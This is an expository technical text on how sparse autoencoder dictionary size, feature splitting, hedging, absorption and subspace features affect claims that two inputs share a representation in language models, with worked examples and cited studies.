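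Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary reduced the squared error by almost 10%. Random variation in training probably explains little of the mismatch, because two dictionaries of the same size matched on 94% of latents. One unmatched latent fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Two sentences containing "make sure" would therefore share a latent at size 1,536 that they could not share at size 768, so a larger dictionary can raise the overlap score as well as lower it.

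Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which composition would produce but simple splitting would not. In the colour example, "blue square" has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, with both "blue" and "square", just above the threshold for a reconstruction latent. A latent that combined three properties equally would have a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so the threshold would class it as novel even though it contains nothing new. The count of novel latents may therefore be too high, but the drop in reconstruction error is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was missing something.

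### Meta-SAEs

A meta-SAE tests whether the latents of a large dictionary are themselves combinations. It is an ordinary SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary and trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild them, using about four meta-latents for each direction.

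The "Einstein" latent decomposed into several meta-latents, including ones for scientists, Germany, famous people and words beginning with a capital E. To check these decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

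Suppose the physicist Max Planck also had his own latent. A sentence about Einstein and a sentence about Planck would share neither latent, but the two latents might break down into smaller parts that include "scientist" and "Germany" in both cases.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Shi and colleagues also point out that it reconstructs decoder weights and does not test activations or interventions. It shows that the "Einstein" direction is partly a sum of more general directions. This could be true of a model that computes "Einstein" from those parts, or of one that has a separate Einstein feature whose direction happens to lie near theirs.

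### Small dictionaries can merge features

A small dictionary can lead to the opposite mistake, where inputs appear to share a representation when they don't. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together because this reduces reconstruction error.

One of their toy cases is easy to work out. Feature 1 appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 10%, and feature 2 never appears alone. The two directions are at right angles, and the autoencoder has a single latent. Let its direction lie at an angle $\theta$ from feature 1 towards feature 2. Ignoring biases and the sparsity penalty, the expected squared error is

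$$E(\theta) = 0.5 - 0.3\cos^2\theta - 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

A latent that represents feature 1 perfectly ($\theta = 0$) has an error of 0.10. The error is lowest, about 0.07, at $\theta \approx 17°$, where the latent contains about 0.3 units of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixing here, because the latent is active on the same inputs whether or not it mixes the two features.

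The mixing produces false sharing when feature 2 can also appear without feature 1. If the features are positively correlated and the penalty is light, the latent again mixes them and fires on some inputs that contain only feature 2. An input with only feature 1 and an input with only feature 2 can then activate the same latent.

Suppose that in the world of coloured shapes, blue things are usually square, and a dictionary has five latents: red, green, circle, triangle and a merged one for "blue or square". If the merged latent fires on either property, the scores are as follows.

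| Inputs | In common | Five latents | Six latents | Nine latents | Cosine of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue square, blue circle | blue | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| blue circle, green circle | circle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| blue circle, red square | nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five latents, the pair with nothing in common scores as high as the two circles.

To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to an existing SAE and continued training both the original and the extended version. If an old latent had absorbed part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, the effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached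 zero. The measure is an average over the dictionary, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular shared latent is a mixture.

Shi and colleagues add that whether a merged latent is an error depends on what the dictionary is meant to recover. If the model itself stores two correlated features in merged form, a dictionary that also merges them describes the model correctly.

### What splitting says about the model

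One explanation of splitting is that the model has the finer features. A model might use digits and letters in base64 differently, or it might have learned something specific about blue squares (that they are a company's logo, say). A combination latent would then be a feature in its own right. To support this explanation, researchers would have to show that the latents produced by a split affect the model's later computation differently, not just that humans can describe them differently.

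The best evidence that splitting can be an artefact comes from a property with only two values. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model represents, among other things, whether the name that appears only once comes first or second. Their SAEs spread this property over ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme. If ten such latents divided the "comes first" prompts equally without overlap, two of these prompts chosen at random would share a latent only 10% of the time.

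Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations drawn from two overlapping clouds of points. An SAE with many random latents had a lower total loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, even with unlimited data. Nothing in the data corresponded to the extra latents. In GPT-2, the position latents were more similar across training runs and datasets than expected by chance, so they are not merely a result of overfitting. They may still not be real features of the model, since an objective that favours splitting could produce similar splits each time. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have distinct causal roles.

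Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, goes further and argues that a sparse sum must split a hierarchy. Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that fires only when "dog" does. An input with a labrador then activates both. As with the blue square, a single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions would reconstruct the input equally well with only one activation. The better dictionary has one latent for labradors and another for other dogs, and the two never fire together.

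Dorrell derives a general condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. For two latents with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$ and an angle $\theta$ between their decoder directions, it requires

$$-\cos\theta \;\in\; \text{the range of } \frac{z_2 - \mu_2}{|\min(z_2 - \mu_2)|} \text{ over inputs with } z_1 = 0,$$

where $\mu_2$ is the mean of $z_2$, and "range" covers everything between the lowest and highest value. Let $z_1$ be "dog" and let $z_2$ be a latent that equals 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The fraction is then −1 when the latent is off and 99 when it is on. If $z_2$ is unrelated to dogs, both values occur on inputs without a dog, and every possible angle is allowed. If $z_2$ is "labrador", it is always off when "dog" is off, so the range shrinks to −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means that the two latents have the same direction. A general latent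 and a special case of it can't both survive as separate latents.

Dorrell tested 3,700 latents of a GPT-2 dictionary, or about 14 million pairs, and found no violations on OpenWebText, the dictionary's training text. But violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent for French loan words fired widely on French Wikipedia, including whenever another latent for words like "as" fired. Two inputs unlike the dictionary's training data can therefore share a latent that indicates little more than that both are in French.

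The theory also predicts that, with unlimited latents, there is an optimal dictionary with one latent for every data point. Two inputs would then share a latent only if their activations lay on the same ray from the decoder's bias vector, and nearly every overlap score would be zero regardless of the model. Real dictionaries are far from this limit. The theory concerns an idealised version of sparse coding with an L1 penalty, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

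Dorrell agrees with Makelov and colleagues that the objective alone can cause splitting. But Dorrell's argument applies to real hierarchies too. A dictionary trained on a model that represents "dog" as a single feature would still split that feature, so splitting is not evidence that the model lacks the general feature. Nor is it evidence that the model has the finer features, because the same split would appear whether or not the model treated them differently. Both explanations are still possible for base64.

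### When a split is worth having

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes replacing sparsity with description length, the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active and how strongly. A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but identifying each one takes more bits.

Consider two properties A and B, each either present or absent. Without splitting, a dictionary has one latent for each. With splitting, it has three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone, and both. Splitting always lowers the average number of active latents, from $p_A + p_B$ to $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$, where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both are present. The description lengths, however, are

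$$H(p_A) + H(p_B) \quad\text{and}\quad H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB}),$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the number of bits needed, on average, to report an event of probability $p$.

Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together on 1%, and the description takes 0.94 bits without the split and 0.95 with it. If they occur together on 8%, the split shortens the description from 0.94 bits to 0.69. With these frequencies, the break-even point is about 2.5%, so on this view a latent for "A and B" is worth having if they occur together more often than that.

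This criterion rules out extreme splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations. They give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one latent per possible input, but this seems to be a mistake. Their formula adds the bits for the activation's strength to the bits for naming the latent, which gives about 2,006. Multiplying the two gives the printed figure. With the corrected figure, the moderate dictionary still gives the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin.

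The criterion doesn't recover the six latents in the colour example. If all nine combinations are equally likely, six latents need $6H(1/3) = 5.5$ bits and nine need $9H(1/9) = 4.5$. Colour and shape are independent here, but the three colours exclude one another, and a code that reports each latent separately wastes bits by ignoring this. A code that used the fact that exactly one colour and one shape always occur would need only $\log_2 9 = 3.2$ bits with either dictionary.

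Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a different code for hierarchies, which first encodes whether an animal is present and encodes whether it is a bird only if one is. This code is never longer than one with separate latents for birds and other animals, but the difference can be tiny. With animals on 10% of inputs and birds on 2%, it averages 0.541 bits per input instead of 0.544.

### Nested dictionaries

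Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to keep general latents by changing the training objective. A Matryoshka SAE (after the Russian nesting dolls) contains several dictionaries, each made up of the first $m$ latents of the whole. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|y - \hat{y}_m\|^2 + \text{an auxiliary term},$$

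where $\hat{y}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. If one of the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ is six, the first six latents have to reconstruct all the coloured shapes without help. Colours and shapes do this perfectly, and no six combinations can. "Blue" would then remain active on both the blue square and the blue circle, even if the full dictionary were much larger.

In a toy model with a known hierarchy, the nested SAE kept general latents active alongside specific ones, while a standard SAE switched them off, which is called feature absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that the nested SAE had less absorption and composition but slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting also reduced splitting on *SAEBench*, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but concludes that it doesn't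 fully solve these problems.

One reason is hedging. The inner dictionaries are small, so they mix correlated features as other small dictionaries do. Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in Matryoshka SAEs than in standard ones. They improved the balance by changing the weights of the different levels, but neither problem went away. A nested dictionary is therefore less likely to miss a common property, but some of the sharing it shows may come from mixing correlated features.

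Shi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nesting builds a hierarchy into the dictionary in advance and doesn't show that the model uses one.

### A fact about the model or about the dictionary?

The strongest reason to say that "shared at dictionary size N" describes only the dictionary is that the score can change while the model stays the same. Nothing in the activations of a blue square and a blue circle makes six latents more correct than nine. If splitting continues towards one latent per data point, a researcher could make almost any shared latent disappear by training a large enough dictionary. Practical usefulness doesn't determine a correct size either. When Leask and colleagues tested how well the single best latent predicted known properties of texts, such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size differed between datasets.

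On the other hand, once a dictionary is fixed, whether a latent fires depends only on the model's activation. Whether two activations both lie in the region where that latent fires is therefore a fact about the model, and a second dictionary with different regions doesn't change it. Similarly, two towns can be in the same country but in different counties, and both are facts about the towns. Some regions also play a part in the model's computation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the "6 plus 9" latent altered the year in the citation as predicted, which would be surprising if the latent were only an arbitrary grouping of inputs.

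The second argument seems right about a claim that specifies the dictionary size, but it doesn't justify the stronger claim that the model represents the two inputs with the same feature, regardless of size. A score of zero in a large dictionary is weak evidence against that stronger claim, because training pushes the score towards zero anyway. A shared latent is better evidence for it in a large dictionary than in a small one, because hedging becomes rarer with size. The 30 million units in Haiku's dictionary therefore count somewhat in favour of the addition result.

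We can't tell from a dictionary whether the network has a feature for blue or nine features for combinations of color and shape, because both give the activations $b+s$ and $b+c$. We can at least test how the later layers use blue by removing the component along $b$ from both activations and comparing the effects on the model's output. If the later layers use blue in the same way for every shape, the two effects should match. If they respond to blue squares in particular, for example as a company's logo, removing blue should affect the square differently from the circle.

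### Comparing across dictionary sizes

The simplest control is to repeat the comparison with dictionaries of several sizes, on both the test pair and baseline pairs. The baseline matters because splitting can lower the score for all pairs. The average number of active latents should also stay roughly constant, since a change in that number may itself change the score. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, it stayed between 35 and 44 across a 128-fold range of sizes. A latent that is shared only in the smallest dictionaries may be a mixture of correlated features. If sharing first appears at a larger size, the smaller dictionaries may have lacked the feature.

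When two inputs stop sharing a latent as the dictionary grows, researchers should check whether the latent has split. They can take the shared latent from the smaller dictionary, find its children in the larger one (latents with similar decoder directions), and count the group as active when any child is active. In the colour example, the children of "blue" are the three blue combinations. Grouping them, and doing the same for the other five properties, brings the score for the blue square and the blue circle back to 1/3.

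The pools must be allowed to overlap, because "blue square" is a child of both "blue" and "square". The connected groups used in stitching would not work here, because they would put all nine combinations in one group, and every pair of inputs would then appear to share it. The researcher should choose the pools before looking at the test pair. Pools also need their own baseline, because they are active more often than single latents. If a latent has 20 children that never fire together, each active on 1% of inputs, the pool is active on 20%, and two unrelated inputs will both activate it 4% of the time.

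A report of the overlap score should also include the cosine similarities between the decoder directions of latents active on only the first input and those of latents active on only the second. Bussmann and colleagues note that when a "punctuation mark" latent splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each new latent's decoder direction still contains the "punctuation mark" direction as a component. When the overlap score is 0, a decoder cosine of 0.5, as for the blue square and the blue circle, therefore suggests a split, while a cosine near zero does not. Interference can also produce such a cosine, so it should be compared with the cosines for unrelated latents in the same dictionary.

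## Words with the same first letter: a common property the dictionary misses

When a latent splits completely, a researcher can see that the general latent is gone and can pool the more specific latents that replaced it. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and seems to work, but doesn't activate on some inputs that have the property. The model can then represent the same property on two inputs while the dictionary shows nothing in common between them.

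Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and studied it with a spelling task. (Two of them later worked on feature hedging as well.)

### A latent for S-words that skips "short"

Each prompt gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. First letters are a convenient property to study because the right answer is clear and the model usually gives it.

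For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the position of the new word. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. Unlike an SAE, it learns from labelled examples. The S probe's weights form a direction that estimates the model's direction for "starts with S". They then searched Google's published dictionaries for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's direction.

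A layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents has an obvious "starts with S" latent, number 6510. It is a fairly good classifier (F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT".

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction and carries the letter information in place of 6510.

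### Why sparsity favours the gap

Let the orthogonal unit vectors $s$ and $t$ be the directions for "starts with S" and the word "short". Whenever $t$ is present, $s$ is too. A dictionary with two latents can have decoder directions $s$ and $t$, or it can absorb the first letter into the latent for "short" and have decoder directions $s$ and $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$.

| Input | Activation | Latents without absorption | Latents with absorption |
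|---|---|---|---|
| another S-word | $s$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | $s+t$ | 1, 1 | 0, $\sqrt{2}$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly, so they differ only in sparsity. On "short", absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by as much as the "blue square" latent did, whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their activations. Combining colours with shapes required more latents, but here the two dictionaries are the same size.

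The overlap score between the two words falls from 1/2 to 0, while the cosine similarity of their activations stays at 0.71.

The general latent doesn't activate on "short" because its encoder learns to subtract the specific feature. If the encoder direction is $s - t$, its dot product is $(s-t)\cdot s = 1$ with the other S-word and $(s-t)\cdot(s+t) = 0$ with "short".

Absorption can also be partial. If the word's latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the letter direction, the activations on "short" sum to

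$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Chanin and colleagues' own proof gives $2-\delta$, because it lets the absorbing latent's decoder vector grow longer than 1. That makes absorption look cheaper than it is in an SAE with decoder vectors of fixed length. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, redo the derivation with fixed lengths and find that the penalty still favours full absorption.

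In a toy test, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four features, one of which was present on 25% of inputs. When a second feature appeared independently on 5% of inputs, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature appeared equally often but only alongside the first, the SAE showed absorption, and the first feature's latent did not fire when the second feature was present. When they also varied the first feature's strength, its latent usually still fired alongside the second feature, but at about 0.22 instead of 1, and it did not fire when the first feature's strength fell to 0.75. Two inputs on which this latent fires at 0.22 and 1 would share it by the presence standard but not by the degree standard, even though the first feature is equally strong in both.

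An incentive for absorption doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 toy SAEs that reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, yet none recovered all the features or merged a pair in the predicted way. Finding out how common absorption is in real dictionaries therefore requires measuring it there.

### Counting absorbed words

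For each letter, Chanin and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. A second latent joins the first if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so an ordinary split (one latent for "L" and one for "l", for example) doesn't count as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate the effect of ablating each active latent, which means setting it to zero. The outcome is the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25.
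4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. "Short" passes easily, because ablating latent 1085 lowers the model's score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changes it by well under 0.5.

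The threshold of 0.025 is very low. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.021, and about one in nine random latents would pass. Chanin and colleagues describe the threshold as a filter that takes little compute, and the absorbing latents they found mostly had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15. The count is too strict in other ways, because it misses words whose letter is spread over several latents and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. The researchers think it underestimates absorption overall, which seems right to me given how often later work found those two patterns.

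They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of Google's and some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the effect of size with a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent does not fire on "Lily", which has its own latent.

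Choosing a less sparse dictionary reduces missed sharing but increases false sharing. In the sparsest dictionaries, letter latents rarely fire on the wrong words but miss many of the right ones, while in the least sparse dictionaries they miss few of the right words but often fire on wrong ones.

The ablation step also limits the method to layers 0 to 17. By about layer 18, attention has moved the information about the first letter from the word's position to the final position, so ablating latents at the word's position no longer affects the answer.

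Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced ablation with a projection, which works at any layer and also captures partial and shared absorption. If $p$ is the probe's direction, latent $i$ contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to the letter, where $a_i$ is its activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. When the main latents account for less than the activation's whole projection onto $p$, the score for that word is

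$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}.$$

If the main latents contribute 3 and others contribute 1, the score is 0.25.

Across seven SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for the nested (Matryoshka) design. Absorption fell when more latents were active. Results on the much smaller Pythia-160M differed, perhaps because that model represents spelling poorly.

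The published settings require no minimum alignment between an absorbing latent and the probe, so any latent with a positive overlap counts, even if the overlap is only interference. This may inflate the scores, but it probably doesn't explain why they fell as more latents were active, since more active latents should mean more interference.

### How far newer designs help

Nested dictionaries reduced absorption the most in these tests. Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a nested dictionary with 65,536 latents and about 40 active per token, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard design that fixes the average number of active latents. The nested dictionary explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. If absorption always prevented the letter latent from activating and affected words independently at these rates, two words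 with the same first letter would share that latent 90% of the time in the nested dictionary and 26% of the time in BatchTopK.

Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For each pair of latents with similar decoder directions, it adds the two latents' values of $\sqrt{\sum z^2}$, where $z$ is a latent's activation and the sum runs over the batch. If 20 of 100 inputs contain only the general feature and 5 contain both the general and the specific feature, the penalty is $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} = 7.24$ without absorption and $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} = 7.63$ with full absorption, so the preference is reversed in favor of no absorption.

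However, the penalty is lowest (7.07) when the specific latent has absorbed a third of the general feature, so the penalty alone favours slight absorption over none. With the more lopsided frequencies that Jin and colleagues measured in a median absorbing pair, the penalty would be lowest at about a tenth, and the general latent would keep firing at 90% strength. They report less splitting and absorption in their tests, with no loss of reconstruction quality.

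*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training data to disrupt the co-occurrence patterns that encourage absorption, and reports lower absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. None of these studies reports eliminating it.

Absorption rates from different papers are not always comparable, because some papers use "absorption" for nearly the reverse failure. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the term for a dictionary that keeps a general latent for "fruit" and loses the ones for "apple" and "pear". They show that this lowers the training loss when the penalty for an active latent exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of specific features present at once and $\alpha$ measures how far each departs from the general one. Two fruits would then share a latent that does not distinguish them. With only one specific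 feature present, as with "short", the threshold is infinite, so this kind of absorption never lowers the loss.

### Does the model treat "short" like other S-words?

The case for absorption depends on the probe. Without it, one could say that latent 6510 correctly represents a category the model uses, S-words other than "short". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs, so the set on which a latent fires is a concept whether or not people have a name for it. The model's correct answer doesn't rule out this reading either, since the model could have memorised the spelling of "short" separately.

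A probe's success may reflect what the probe learned in training and not what the model represents. A standard check, which *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels and compare the scores. Chanin and colleagues tested their probes on the 20% of tokens left out of training. This serves a similar purpose, because memorising a list of S-words would not help with a new one. But a vocabulary contains several versions of the same word, with different capitals or a leading space. If "Short" was in the training set and "short" in the test set, the probe could have learned about that particular word. Splitting the data by word instead of by token would rule this out.

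If the probe does generalise, a single latent could have covered "short" as well, because a latent with a simple threshold fires on one side of a flat boundary, and a linear probe separates inputs with the same kind of boundary. The gap would then come from how the SAE was trained, not from where "short" lies among the activations.

That still leaves open whether the model uses the probe direction. The best evidence that it does is a second ablation, in which Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and ablated the remainder. Because the latent's cosine with the probe direction is 0.12, the remainder has 98.6% of the latent's squared length, yet ablating it had no significant effect on the spelling. Nearly all the effect of ablating the whole latent came from its small component along the probe direction, which also separates other S-words from the rest.

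In an editing experiment on other words, Chanin and colleagues set the latent for each word's real first letter to zero and turned on the latent for a different letter. In layers 7 to 9, edits using the best dictionaries often changed the model's answer, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because zeroing a latent that is already inactive leaves the original letter in place.

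This is good evidence that "short" and many other S-words share a direction the model uses for spelling. The evidence is weaker for the other absorbed words, because the automatic count doesn't repeat the second ablation for each of them.

### Checking a pair when the latent is silent

The first control is to project both activations onto the probe direction, as in the readout test for the toy model. The probe's training set should exclude both words and all their variants. For the letter S, the baseline should include words like "circle", in case the probe responds to the sound. Random directions and probes trained on shuffled labels show what results to expect by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* uses both of these controls and scales each comparison by the control's spread, because the two differ more in spread than in average.

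Claims about whole groups of words also need a chance baseline. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues had planned to measure whether the members of a family share a top latent, but they found that a baseline of $1/K$ for a family of $K$ members dominated the scores.

If both words project strongly onto $p$ but the letter latent is inactive on one of them, the next step is to rank that word's active latents by their contribution $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ and ablate the largest twice, first completely and then leaving its component along $p$ in place. If that latent has absorbed the letter, the model's score for the correct letter should fall after the first ablation but not after the second. Both ablations must happen before attention moves the letter information to other token positions.

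An interchange intervention would test the pair more directly. If we take the part of the activation on "short" that lies in the space of the 26 letter directions and copy it into the run on "dog", the model should answer S. Copying from a word on which latent 6510 does fire should have the same effect, and copying from a word that starts with D should leave the answer unchanged.

A latent's silence on a word may be only weak evidence against sharing, depending on how often the latent misses words that have the property. Suppose the latent almost never fires on words without the property. If it misses 49% of the words that have it, silence is only about twice as likely on a word without the property as on a word with it. If it misses 5%, silence is about twenty times as likely, and a researcher could reasonably start to doubt that the two words share the feature.

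## Months of the year: a common subspace split among many latents

A single direction is enough to represent whether a word starts with S, because the answer is either yes or no. The month of the year needs more than one dimension. The months repeat in a cycle, so placing each one beside both of its neighbours takes a circle rather than a straight line.

Language models seem to have learned such circles. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, which builds on work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) recorded the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model, at the names of months and weekdays. For each sentence, they subtracted the average over the names, leaving only the differences between names. When they plotted these differences along the directions of greatest variation, the months formed one ring and the weekdays another.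 Locating a point on a ring takes two numbers, so the feature here is a plane rather than a direction.

### What January and July have in common

In an idealised ring, let $p$ and $q$ be unit vectors at right angles, and number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December. Month $j$ then has the vector

$$y_j = \cos(30^\circ j)\, p + \sin(30^\circ j)\, q.$$

The cosine similarity of two months depends only on how far apart they are. It is 0.87 for January and February, 0 for January and April, and −1 for January and July. Yet all twelve vectors are combinations of the same $p$ and $q$.

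January and July share a representation in the sense that the model represents both as positions in the same plane, but their vectors are as far apart as those of two months can be. Similarly, rooms at 10 °C and 30 °C have different temperatures on one scale. The two months share a variable (the time of year) but not its value, and a claim that inputs share a representation should specify whether they share the variable or the value.

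Cosine similarity can't detect the common variable. The similarity between January and April is 0, the same as the average for unrelated inputs, and January's average similarity to the other eleven months is −0.09.

The scores also depend on subtracting the average. Suppose every month's activation also has a component of length 3 outside the plane, meaning roughly "this is a month". The cosine between January and July is then (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8 instead of −1. The months do share this component, but a single latent could represent it, and it could exist without the ring.

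### Why single directions cut up a plane

Each latent adds one fixed direction, so the number of latents a ring requires depends on how many may be active at once. If only one may be active, that latent has to point almost straight at the month's vector. A latent at an angle $\varphi$ from a vector of length 1 leaves an error of at least $\sin\varphi$. Keeping the error below 0.1 limits each latent to an arc of 11.5 degrees, so the whole ring requires 32 latents. Keeping it below 0.05 requires 63.

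If two latents can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct every month perfectly. They could point at January, April, July and October, since every other month is a positive combination of two of these.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. Suppose a feature fills a patch of a $d$-dimensional subspace, at distance $t$ from the origin, and the dictionary may use at most $k$ latents for it at once. If $k < d$, the number of latents $L$ needed to keep every error below $\varepsilon$ satisfies

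$$L \;\geq\; C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The idea is that $k$ latents span only a $k$-dimensional space, and they reconstruct well only the points within $\varepsilon$ of it. Those points form a thin layer, so the dictionary needs many such layers to cover the patch, and more as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For an eight-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error multiplies the bound by 128. With four active latents, halving the error only doubles it. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the bound no longer applies, and $d$ latents are enough (if their activations may be negative).

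But the theorem may not explain much about months in Mistral. It assumes that the feature varies continuously, whereas twelve fixed points need at most twelve latents. For a plane, it also applies only when $k = 1$. The Mistral dictionary that Dalili and Mahdavi examined has 285 active latents per token on average, so it could easily have used two for the month.

The L1 penalty is a better explanation. The activations of the four latents above sum to 1.24 on average over the twelve months, whereas with one latent per month the sum is always 1. The same kind of reduction favoured a "blue square" latent. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a feature's values are spread evenly in all directions of its subspace and the penalty is not too large, adding any new direction within the subspace lowers the expected loss, even if the existing latents already span the subspace. Their proof does not cover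 dictionaries that fix the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty.

The overlap score depends on how the dictionary divides the subspace among latents. February and March both activate the January and April latents in the four-latent dictionary, so they score 1 there, but they score 0 in the twelve-latent dictionary.

### Groups of directions that switch on together

Dalili and Mahdavi propose replacing each latent with a group of several decoder directions. The encoder computes a short list of coordinates for every group and keeps only the groups whose coordinates are largest overall. Using more coordinates within an active group does not increase the number of active groups, so there is no longer a reason to split a plane among several latents. January and July can activate the same group with different coordinates, so the group represents the variable and the coordinates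 represent its value.

They tested this separation on GPT-2 with ten families of words, such as weekdays and colours. For each family, they chose the unit or units that best detected it, then used the activations to predict which member was present. One group of six directions gave 86.2% accuracy, compared with at most 68.9% for up to six ordinary latents.

On Mistral-7B, they selected the units that fire on at least 20% of occurrences of some month's name but on less than 1% of other text. This gave 77 latents from an ordinary SAE and 8 groups from their SAE. Twelve of the latents dominate different stretches of the ring but account for only 28% of the selected latents' activity on month names, while two of the groups account for 67% of the selected groups' activity. Within the dominant group, the averages for the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order.

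Comparing 77 latents with 8 groups exaggerates the difference, because each group has eight directions, for a total of 64. The ordinary SAE was also an existing one with twice as many decoder directions, and it had 285 active per token, compared with 80 for the grouped SAE. The more meaningful result is that a single group contains the whole ring.

Groups performed worse than ordinary designs in a matched comparison on GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how much of its ability to predict the next token remained. The groups preserved 98.7% and the ordinary designs 99.6% to 99.7%, so the groups lost three to four times as much. Automatic descriptions also predicted a group's activity less accurately than a latent's (83%, compared with 86% to 88%).

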